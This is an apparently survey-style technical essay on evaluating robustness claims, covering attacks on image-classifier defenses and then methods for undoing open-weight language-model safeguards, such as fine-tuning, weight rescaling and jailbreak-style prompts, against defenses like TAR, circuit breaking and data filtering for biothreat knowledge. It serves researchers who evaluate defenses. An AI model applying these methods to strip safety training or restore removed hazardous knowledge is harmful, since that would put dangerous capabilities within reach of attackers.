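Attacks on some defenses need both EOT and BPDA. ME-Net deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image with a procedure that has no usable derivative. Its designers used BPDA and restarted the attack many times, but they didn't average the gradient over several random draws at each step. Averaging over 40 draws per step reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. For the version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

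An attacker facing a randomized defense has to sample new random choices at each step. The original evaluation of the random resizing defense attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and Athalye and colleagues found that the adversarial images worked only for those patterns. Averaging finished adversarial images doesn't help much either. The Mixup Inference paper, whose defense blends each input with random other images, averaged the results of several weak PGD attacks and reported about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues calculated the gradient through all the blends at each step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defense.

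EOT doesn't fix an attack that optimizes the wrong loss. *The Odds are Odd* describes a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift in an unusual way. Its designers had already tried PGD with EOT, and most attacks failed. PGD made the classifier abnormally confident, which the detector flagged. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each adversarial image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none when the attack also used EOT.

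An attack can sometimes break a randomized defense without averaging. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that ordinary PGD broke random ensembles of networks that shared an architecture, because images that fooled one network also fooled the others. PGD failed on ensembles of more varied networks.

### Changing variables

Reparameterization is for vanishing and exploding gradients, which often come from defenses that process the image in a loop. It removes the loop from the calculation. Let g be the loop and f the classifier after it. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, and searches over z instead of over the image:

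$$x=h(z),\qquad g(h(z))=h(z)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f\big(g(h(z))\big)=f\big(h(z)\big)$$

Suppose a defense moves a point on a plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1, using a thousand tiny steps. The attacker can describe points on the circle by their angle, h(z) = (cos z, sin z). The defense's steps don't move a point already on the circle, so the attacker can leave them out when calculating the gradient with respect to z. The attacker still has to find a point within the allowed distance of the original input.

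The technique fails if the loop moves points that it should leave unchanged. When Athalye and colleagues used Defense-GAN's image generator as h, the defense's imprecise search moved such points, so they used BPDA instead, with the partial success reported earlier. They also used BPDA on PixelDefend's loop, because an approximate derivative is another way to avoid a long chain of multiplications.

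### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the CrossMax defense and claimed about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, they reported about 78% and 51%, which would have set records on both datasets. They had noticed that when an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, its middle layers often still classified the image as a dog. CrossMax therefore discards the most extreme score for each class, so that an attacker can't succeed by strongly fooling a single layer.

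They also had evidence that seemed to rule out masked gradients. When they started from a blank image and ran an attack toward a particular class, the result had recognizable features of that class. They hypothesized that a model is robust if attacks on it usually produce changes that make sense to people.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the defense from its public code. On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack described earlier reduced its accuracy to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack reduced it to 47.9% and the PGD attack to 13.8%.

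A separate attack based on APGD reduced robust accuracy to 13.8% and 15.9%. It first allowed changes of up to three times the budget, then twice the budget, and returned to the normal limit for the last 40% of the run. This is legitimate because the final image must stay within the budget. When an image counted as robust only if both attacks failed on it, robust accuracy was 10.9% and 13.6%. Because two separately developed attacks gave similar results, another programming mistake is less likely to explain the low figures.

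Before the correction, Fort (2025) reported in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the first attack had exceeded the budget by up to 20 times. He said the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" under a properly limited attack, and that the resulting changes often make sense to people. Zhang and colleagues called the remaining robustness "very small" and found that only some of the changes were recognizable.

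The two descriptions don't conflict much. An undefended network would score close to 0%, so 11% is an improvement, but ordinary adversarial training keeps over 40%. The corrected results refute the level of robustness originally claimed for the public version, but they aren't a direct test of the models behind the 72% and 78% figures, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released.

### Can a program design the attack?

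Even if breaking defenses is now mostly a matter of carefully applying known techniques, as Zhang and colleagues say, a program may not be able to do it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They wrote that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They also noted that AutoAttack had only partly broken two defenses that they broke completely, and that it could not be applied directly to many of the others, such as those with detectors.

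This argument is strong against a fixed suite of attacks, but weaker against a program that examines each defense before choosing an attack. Someone could design a defense to beat that program too, but they could also design one to beat any particular human expert.

Yao and colleagues built such a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, from techniques in earlier adaptive attacks. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or using BPDA. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and repeats this with twice as many images each time until one combination remains. It runs the whole search again on the images still unbroken, and ends up with a sequence of three attacks. An image counts as broken only if it fools the original defense.

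On ten of 24 models, the program lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, it found attacks of similar strength that typically ran twice as fast. One detector defense had 77.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 39.54% under the program's three attacks. A sequence of eight attacks lowered that to 26.87%, compared with 31.6% under the best earlier attacks on that defense. On five leading adversarially trained networks, the program lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points more than AutoAttack did.

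The largest gains needed more computation. For a k-winners-take-all network at a budget of 4, the program reduced accuracy only from 64.91% to 63.56% with its usual time limit of at most 3 seconds per image. With 30 seconds per image, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%, but the attack took 38 hours.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the program could find substitutes for attacks missing from its library. They removed the method that Tramèr and colleagues had used to reduce the k-winners-take-all model to 0.16%, and the program found another that reduced it to 2.31%. For the detector in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the program's attack left 3.07%, compared with 0% for the handmade attack. An evaluator would have rejected both defenses based on either attack. But the library came from studying past attacks, so success on older defenses doesn't show that the program could handle a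 new kind of obstacle. Yao and colleagues agree that experts still have to invent new types of attack.

Language models could in principle write the missing pieces. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on the 2020 study, later helped create *AutoAdvExBench* to test this. It contains 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. A language-model agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original level.

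General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The researchers then built an agent that worked in four stages. These are the numbers of published defenses, out of 51, on which each model completed each stage:

| Stage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 15 | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 12 | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 8 | 13 |
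| Make PGD work | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses but only six of the published ones (the paper also gives this second figure as nine). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the simplified defenses. Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

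They also struggled to adapt attacks to particular defenses. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the gradient of a faulty component with the gradient of the sum of all the pixels. This has the form of BPDA, but the sum is unrelated to what the component computes. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

These results date from March 2025, so they set a minimum for what language models can do but don't measure later models' progress. The maximum possible score is also unclear, because some of the 51 defenses may be too robust for any attack to halve their accuracy. The benchmark's designers suggest extending it to defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training.

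For now, a failed automatic search is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed run of AutoAttack, because the search covers more kinds of attack. It still can't replace an attempt to break the defense by someone who understands it.

### When to stop

An evaluator can stop once the attack has removed the improvement that the designers claimed. Under attack, the accuracy of a network with Mixup Inference ended within 1.4 points of the same network's accuracy without it, so a stronger attack would mostly have tested the underlying network. Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without its image processing and could not get its accuracy below 10%. They therefore didn't expect to reduce the full defense's accuracy much below 15%.

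It is harder to decide when to stop attacking if some of the defense's improvement remains. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the two versions of asymmetrical adversarial training to 11% and 37%, and explained why they thought further attacks would gain little. The networks were simple and had no obvious cause of gradient masking, and the attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts reduced accuracy by only one more point. They also cited the designers' finding that attacks on the detectors produced recognizable images. This last reason now looks weak, because the attacks in Ensemble Everything Everywhere produced recognizable images too.

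To make a surviving claim credible, the designers should publish a record of what they tried. For each attempt, the record should give the suspected weakness, the attack that tested it and the accuracy that remained. It should also show that the attack had converged, and that the attack succeeded once they removed the suspected obstacle. A long list of similar attacks adds little. One of the thirteen papers used three attacks so close to PGD that if one failed, the others probably would too.

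The last attack has to come after the last change to the defense. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the final evaluation of a model on test data. If designers change a defense because an attack succeeded, their earlier failed attacks are evidence only about the old version, and they need to design a new attack for the new one.

Designers should also release the code and trained model, so that people with no stake in the defense can attack it too. Only four of the nine defenses from 2018 had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues studied them. By 2020, the designers of all thirteen defenses had published their code or shared it on request. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has one of the strongest records against outside attacks. Over three years, these attacks, including AutoAttack, lowered its published robust accuracy by only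 three percentage points.

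## Which warning signs carry over to fine-tuning resistance

An attacker who downloads a language model can train it further as well as choose its inputs. The warning signs for image attacks assume that the model stays fixed, so an evaluator has to check which ones still apply when the attack changes its weights. Several do, because they depend only on the fact that an attacker with more options can't do worse than one with fewer. Others depend on properties of an image budget that a training budget doesn't share.

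### The claim in symbols

Let θ be the weights of the released model, and let a be one complete training run, including its data, optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and random seed. The run produces new weights a(θ). Let C(a) be the cost of the run, H a model's score on the removed material, and U its score on general ability. The released model resists fine-tuning within a budget B if

$$H(a(\theta)) < h \quad \text{for every run } a \text{ with } C(a)\le B \text{ and } U(a(\theta))\ge u$$

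Here h is the score at which the defender would concede that the behavior has come back, and u is the minimum general ability the model must keep. The minimum excludes runs that wreck the model, because an attacker gains little from a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph. Some defenses rely on this condition. SEAM, for example, trains a model so that learning harmful material damages its other abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests SEAM and one other defense.

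An equivalent form gives the price of the cheapest successful attack:

$$B^*(\theta)=\min\{\,C(a) : H(a(\theta))\ge h,\; U(a(\theta))\ge u\,\}$$

The claim is true if B* is greater than B. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of B* that counts the training steps the fastest attack in a stated family needs to bring the loss on the attacker's data down to a chosen level. Each attack's loss is averaged over its random choices. A real attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result, so the average can overstate resistance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reran published attacks on two defenses with five random seeds each, and the best runs broke both.

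As with robust accuracy, attacks give only an upper bound: a successful run that costs c proves that B* is at most c.

### A budget with no natural size

Limits on how much an attacker may change an image are small so that the correct label stays the same. Nothing similar limits how far an attacker may move a model's weights, so evaluators have to guess at attackers' resources to set a budget. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

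The resources an attack requires can also be measured in several ways, and a defense can look strong on one measure and weak on another. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, mention tokens (words or parts of words), steps, compute and effort. They write that defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside researchers have found resistance to only several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because 300 steps with 32 examples each use 9,600 examples. *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. It was created because papers each chose their own attacks, threat models and metrics. Under its shared tests, the defenses that developers add after pretraining largely failed.

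A fine-tuning attack can also succeed partially, for example by recovering a third of the missing knowledge, whereas an image's label is either right or wrong. On a test with four choices per question, a model that guesses scores about 25%. If the undefended model scores 50% and the defended model scores 40% after the attack, the attack has closed 60% of the gap between guessing and the undefended score. The evaluator should report the score at several budgets, since a defense that holds at 1,000 steps may fail at 1,100.

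The worst case also has a different form. An image attacker can use a different attack on every image, which is why Carlini and colleagues take the minimum image by image. A fine-tuning attacker usually produces one model and uses it for every prompt. Let s(a(θ), q) be 1 if the fine-tuned model answers question q correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\max_{a}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{q}\; s(a(\theta),q)\;\;\le\;\;\operatorname*{mean}_{q}\;\max_{a}\; s(a(\theta),q)$$

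Suppose one fine-tuning run recovers the answers to questions 1 to 5 out of ten, and another recovers the answers to 6 to 10. The best single run scores 50%, while taking the better run for each question gives 100%. An attacker can't reach 100% this way, because choosing the better run for each question would require already knowing the answers. So for knowledge, the best single run's score is the figure to report. The per-question score is more realistic when the attacker can easily recognize success, for instance when the model either refuses a request or complies.

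Evaluators of fine-tuning resistance, like those of other robustness claims, should report the attacker's best result rather than the average over runs. One successful fine-tuning run compromises the model for all prompts, and the attacker can share the new weights with anyone.

### The signs and their counterparts

| Sign on an image classifier | Counterpart in fine-tuning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
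| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | An attack with less access, less relevant data or no training beats fine-tuning | Holds |
| An unlimited attack fails | Very long training on the removed material fails to bring it back | Holds, but success proves less |
| One step beats many | A short run beats a long one | Holds if restated |
| A larger budget lowers the success rate | The best checkpoint so far gets worse as the budget grows | Holds if restated |
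| Images made on another model beat a direct attack | A weight change copied from an undefended model beats direct training | Holds if restated, apparently untested |
| Random sampling succeeds where PGD fails | Random weight changes succeed where training fails | Holds if restated, apparently untested |
| Success still rises when the iterations double | The score still rises when the training steps double | Fails |

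### Weaker attackers that do better

Access to the weights can't make an attacker weaker, so if prompts alone bring back more of the removed behavior than fine-tuning does, the evaluator has set up the fine-tuning badly. The same is true of unrestricted training if a restricted kind recovers more. In the published results for TAR, a defense that trains a model against simulated attacks, training a small set of added weights (LoRA) largely undid the defense, while training all the weights with the same settings recovered only part of the removed knowledge. Qi and colleagues reran the full-weight attack, and its best runs recovered most of that knowledge.

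Kuo and colleagues report that attacks without any training succeeded on 16% to 96% of harmful requests to models with fine-tuning defenses, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes similar weaknesses in other safeguarded models. If fine-tuning succeeds less often than a training-free attack on the same model and requests, the fine-tuning attack was too weak to test the defense. A defender whose claim covered only fine-tuning can fairly point that out, but the measurement is still unreliable, because a competent training run should need to change little in a model that already complies without training.

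### What unlimited training proves

Casper and colleagues state as a general rule that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Long enough training on the removed material should therefore bring it back in any model. If very long training still fails, something is wrong with the attack, and its failure at a smaller budget is not evidence that the model resists fine-tuning.

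A successful fine-tuning attack is harder to interpret than a successful attack on an image classifier. An image attack leaves the classifier unchanged, so its success proves that the adversarial example existed all along. Fine-tuning changes the model, so a successful run may have uncovered knowledge that the defense only hid, or it may have taught the model the material for the first time. For example, if a model answers virology questions correctly after 10,000 steps of training on virology papers, the evaluator has learned very little about what knowledge the model had before.

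Whether the knowledge is still in the model doesn't affect the formal claim, since the attacker reaches the score either way, but it matters for predicting what other attacks would do. If the knowledge is still there, an untried attack may uncover it with fewer resources. If it is gone, the attacker has to supply it, which takes data as well as compute.

Training on unrelated text can sometimes show that a defense hid knowledge rather than removing it. General encyclopedia articles teach a model almost no virology, so if training on them restores a high virology score, the model must have had the knowledge already. Qi and colleagues found something close to this with TAR, where training on text whose content the defense was meant to preserve recovered much of the knowledge it was meant to remove. An early version of that text contained biology by mistake, so encyclopedia articles make a cleaner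 test. If the score doesn't rise, the knowledge may be gone, or recovering it may take a more direct attack.

### Longer runs and more runs

A larger training budget includes every shorter run, because the attacker can stop early. But the model at the end of a long run may be worse than one from the middle. It may have memorized the attack data, or lost so much general ability that it falls below the floor. So final scores that fall as the budget grows don't prove that the attack is broken. The evaluator should save checkpoints throughout the run and take the highest score among those above the floor, since that score cannot fall as the budget grows.

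The best score an attacker can reach within a given training budget takes some care to calculate. Many runs lower the learning rate on a schedule that depends on the planned length, so the first 1,000 steps of a 2,000-step run differ from a complete 1,000-step run. The evaluator therefore has to count the shorter run's best result toward the larger budget as well. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result. On a four-choice test with 868 questions, a guessing model's score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the best of 20 independent guessers would beat 25% by nearly 3 points on average. An evaluator can avoid this inflation by choosing the checkpoint on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

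The doubling check doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. For images, the number of iterations measures how hard the attacker searches, while ε separately limits the change to the image. In fine-tuning, the steps are part of the attacker's budget. More steps on relevant text teach the model more, so a working attack should produce a score that keeps rising.

To test whether the search is finished, the evaluator can keep the budget per run at B and double the number of runs, using new seeds and settings. If the best result still improves, stronger attacks probably remain. The threat model should specify whether failed runs count toward the budget. Five runs on the same documents use five times the compute of one run, but no more data.

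### One step, copied changes and random changes

Comparing a full run with a single training step is a weak check, because one step uses only one batch of text and usually changes little. Comparing short and long runs is more useful. If 50 steps at a high learning rate restore more of the removed capability than 1,000 steps at a low one do, the long run has bad settings, even if its loss fell smoothly.

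The counterpart of a transfer attack is to copy a weight change from the undefended model. The evaluator fine-tunes the undefended model, subtracts its old weights from its new ones, and adds the difference to the defended model. If this recovers more of the removed material than training the defended model directly, the direct attack was too weak. The method needs two models whose weights correspond, as they often do when a developer adds a defense to a finished model. It generally won't work for two models trained separately from scratch, because the same position in each network can end up with a different role. Even when the weights correspond, a failed copy is weak evidence of robustness, since the defense may have moved the weights so far that the old change no longer works.

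Nobody seems to have tried this as a check on a fine-tuning defense. The closest existing technique is merging the weights of several models. Casper and colleagues list it among the modifications that researchers have yet to study adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. Their list also includes pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing weights with less precision) and distillation (training a new model on the old one's outputs).

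Random changes to the weights also appear to be untested as a check on fine-tuning attacks. If they restored answers that fine-tuning couldn't, the fine-tuning attack would clearly be at fault. The evaluator would learn almost nothing from a failure to restore answers, because random sampling was already a weak way to search the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph, and even a modest language model has billions of weights.

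### Comparison with a model that never learned the material

Quick relearning doesn't by itself show that a defense left knowledge behind. Rosati and colleagues give a minimal example. A model has one weight, a, and outputs a·x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x itself. At a = 0 the output is always 0, so it carries no information about the answer. The loss is

$$L(a)=\tfrac12\,(a-1)^2,\qquad L'(0)=-1$$

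and one gradient step of size 1 takes a from 0 to 1, where the loss is zero. This model never knew the task and learned it in a single step, because the task was easy for it.

The evaluator therefore needs a reference model that never learned the material but is as similar as possible to the defended model, with the same architecture and the same training data minus the relevant documents. The evaluator then runs the same attacks on both models. Suppose the reference model needs 5,000 steps to reach the threshold. If the defended model needs only 100, it has kept something that makes relearning quick. If it also needs about 5,000, the result is consistent with real removal. If it needs 50,000, the defense is also obstructing training, because an attacker would need only 5,000 steps if the knowledge were simply missing.

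Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a defense of this obstructing kind. They trained models with up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the reference models, they ranked documents by medical content with a classifier, removed the top-ranked documents until they had cut 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. They trained the defended models on the same filtered data, but after every 50 ordinary steps they added one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the data.

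At the largest size, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against the filtered model and 2.09 million against the defended model, about 20 times as many. Adding RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the target material toward a random direction, to the finished filtered model raised the requirement only to 0.15 million. At half the size, before the attack, RMU had damaged the model's medical answers slightly more than the new defense had, yet the attacker needed only a tenth as many tokens to undo RMU. A low score before the attack is therefore a poor guide to resistance.

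The filtered models were imperfect references. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a short book, isn't enough to teach a model medicine, so the filter had probably left a good deal of medical knowledge in place. Much of the early improvement may have come from adapting to the style of research papers. But the defended models also stayed behind the filtered ones on medical questions until the end of the attack, so the obstruction affected more than style. Even so, within the attack budget, every model in the study came to predict PubMed papers as well as the model trained on everything.

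### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built reference models of this kind at a larger scale and also tested filtering as a defense. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter starts with a list of keywords, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military uses. A document with at least two of the keywords is suspect. The strong version of the filter removes every suspect document, 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase on selected text. The weak version does the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it runs a classifier on the suspect documents and removes only those classified as harmful, 4.96% of the total. The classifier used less than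 1% of the compute for training the model. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers measured the removed knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so a model could score far above guessing without learning any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used a version in which the model never sees the choices together, and the evaluator compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

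O'Brien and colleagues' main comparison was with circuit breaking, a defense for finished models. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text while preserving its activity on ordinary text. They applied it to the unfiltered model, both alone and with extra training against disturbances to the model's internal activity.

The attack made two passes through the 24,453 documents, for 305 million tokens in total. Each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 tokens, so the attack took about 9,300 steps. The advertised figures of "up to 10,000 steps" and 300 million tokens are fair round numbers, though half of the tokens were repeats. Two of the runs on each model trained all the weights, and two used LoRA.

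The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than models with circuit breaking did, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defenses. Training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, gave the clearest evidence about hidden knowledge. It quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Since WikiText couldn't have taught the models that much specialized biology, the models with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge.

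The filtered models' worst-case robustness is less certain. The plots show the mean and standard deviation of four runs, but the formal claim depends on the best run. All four runs used the same learning rate, although the researchers say they tuned their attacks as well as they could. They also acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more.

They also call the compute budget modest. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run several thousand. They expect data to be the main obstacle, because WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Part of that sum paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

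No amount of resistance to fine-tuning would stop a filtered model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by prompts with the relevant passage. A claim about fine-tuning resistance therefore has to specify whether the attacker may supply documents when H is measured.

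The method's usefulness also seems to depend on what the developer wants to remove. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise facts, so a model can learn it quickly even if it never saw examples in training. If so, a reference model is less useful for tendencies, because both models would learn them within a few steps regardless of the defense.

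### Faster training without changing the model's answers

Rosati and colleagues argue that the apparent resistance of the filtered models comes from the particular numbers used to store the network. A language model's attention mechanism sets how much each word influences another by multiplying a "query" by a "key". If the attacker multiplies all the query weights by a number α and divides all the key weights by α, the products and the model's output stay the same, but training proceeds at a different speed.

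If one query weight and one key weight both equal 1, their product is 1. The gradient of the product with respect to each weight is the other weight, so a gradient step that raises the product, with learning rate 0.01, moves both weights to 1.01 and the product to about 1.02. With α = 8, the weights start at 8 and 0.125, and their product is still 1. The same step moves them to about 8.001 and 0.205, which raises the product to about 1.64.

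Rosati and colleagues rescaled the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from Deep Ignorance, then trained them for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

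They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once the evaluator accounts for scaling, but the results support a weaker conclusion. The rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions, but a model can do well on those by memorizing the answers. On held-out questions, rescaling narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only three runs per setting and standard deviations between 2 and 5 points, the remaining gap could be a real effect of filtering or chance. A fair comparison would also give the unfiltered model its fastest scaling. The slowed version, with α = 1/24, shows that a model can appear resistant without losing any knowledge, but an attacker would never slow a model down.

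The experiment still lowers the measured resistance of the filtered model. Rescaling takes one pass over the query and key weights and needs no extra data, and it raised held-out accuracy by almost 9 points at the same number of steps. The exact relation between scaling and speed holds for plain gradient descent, but other training methods need their own analysis. The test also used only about 3% as many steps as the original attack, so it can't show what rescaling would do over a full-length run.

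A smaller experiment shows how scaling can mislead even an evaluator who has a reference model. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a task until it reached 91.7% accuracy, then scrubbed the task from its weights. Accuracy fell to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The scrubbed model needed about 252 steps to relearn the task, while a copy that had never learned it needed about 75. From this comparison alone, an evaluator would conclude that scrubbing had left nothing useful behind and had even made the task harder to learn. But when the researchers rescaled the scrubbed model with α = 32 in one of the runs, the number of steps fell from 280 to 25.

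That is only one run, and rescaling might also speed up the untaught copy. An evaluator should therefore search for the strongest attack on each model separately, including the rescaling that makes it learn fastest, before comparing the models' learning speeds.

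## Running a fine-tuning attack strong enough to count

An evaluator of fine-tuning resistance has many settings to choose, and one poor choice can make a weak defense look strong. A thorough evaluation goes roughly in this order:

1. Set the score that counts as recovery and the general ability that the model must keep.
2. Choose models for comparison, including at least one that the attack ought to break.
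3. Vary the learning rate, the optimizer and its schedule, the training text, the length of the run and the random seed. Train all the weights in some runs and use LoRA in others.
4. Find out how the defense makes runs fail, and design new runs that avoid the obstacle.
5. Report the strongest run, with its scores throughout training.

TAR, the defense that trains a model against simulated attacks, illustrates why these steps matter. Its designers listed the settings of every attack they ran, and other researchers repeated some of those attacks with small changes.

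### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted adversarial training to attackers who change the weights. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, and trained it to turn its internal activity on hazardous text into random noise. This lowered its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, to 27.3%, which is close to guessing. But fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average, so they added a second stage of training that minimizes

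$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights and a is a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps. The loss L_TR is low if the model still does badly on hazardous text after the attack, and L_retain is low if the model still handles ordinary text well before the attack. The two λ values weight these losses.

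An exact gradient of the first term would have to pass back through all 64 training steps. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed change to the weights. It computes the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it to the weights from before the attack. Each simulated attack also provides the results of several shorter ones. For example, its weights after 20 steps are the same as those a 20-step attack would have produced. The full procedure repeats this 750 times.

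The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the designers rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few steps, but later steps brought it down again. Rewarding high entropy worked better. It pushes the attacked model toward giving every next token the same probability. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a model in that state has a loss of log 128,256, or about 11.8. In one test the attacker's loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps, although TAR had trained only against 64-step attacks.

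Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 attacks on the biology version. Average accuracy afterward was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU, the older unlearning method, and 70.5% for the original model. Across 24 attacks, accuracy averaged 27.1% on chemistry and 28.6% on cybersecurity. The defense also lowered the biology version's accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

Most of the 26 attacks were similar, so they covered less than their number suggests. All ran for 500 steps, 20 trained on the same collection of biology text, and there were only three learning rates across all 26. The optimizer, batch size and schedule varied a little, and two attacks used LoRA.

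They reported that resistance varied under LoRA and at some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not included. They also reported that failed attacks usually left the model with poor general ability. They consider this the attacker's problem, but an ordinary user's fine-tuned model may also perform badly if the data happens to contain hazardous text.

An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that trained on ordinary and hazardous text in sequence. Adding a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulations lowered accuracy after 500-step attacks of the same kind from 58.7% to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that designers can patch particular weaknesses. The result also suggests that TAR's resistance depends heavily on which attacks its designers simulated, so an evaluator learns most from testing other attacks.

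### Deciding what counts as recovery

The evaluator needs a reliable score for the removed material before starting the attack. The usual WMDP procedure gives the model a question and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as its next token. The first public version of TAR scored about 25% this way. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answers from the model's full replies. TAR then scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

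TAR's designers traced this to biology text accidentally included in the data used to preserve general abilities, and a retrained version didn't have the problem. An evaluator who had used only the standard format would have missed the problem. Trying a few prompt formats takes little compute compared with fine-tuning, and the evaluator should use the one that gets the highest score.

The evaluator should judge the score after the attack, not just how much it rose. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) show why in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They added random noise to many of the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which lowered its accuracy on cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text then lowered it by another 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for a model that had gone through their own unlearning method. The noisy model seems more robust if judged by the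 change alone, but it had lost little knowledge for the attack to restore.

Ruined models cause the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues also tried three simple rules for choosing which weights to delete from a smaller model. Each removed the target knowledge, and fine-tuning did not restore it. But each also reduced the model's general usefulness score to zero, and after fine-tuning the score was still at most 0.013, compared with 0.593 for a healthy model.

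The earlier definition of fine-tuning resistance requires the attacked model to keep a minimum level of general ability. A ruined model would satisfy this definition trivially, because no short attack could raise its general ability to the minimum. The evaluator therefore has to apply the minimum to the released model too.

A single test of general ability can also be misleading. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qi and colleagues found that the retrained version of TAR scored 55.0%, against 65.7% for the original model. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that the model works through in writing, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. The model often wrote nonsense, and it gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" MMLU cannot detect this because it only compares the probabilities of four answer letters. The minimum should therefore include tasks in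 which the model writes out its answers, some of them on harmless topics close to the removed material.

### Checking that the attack works

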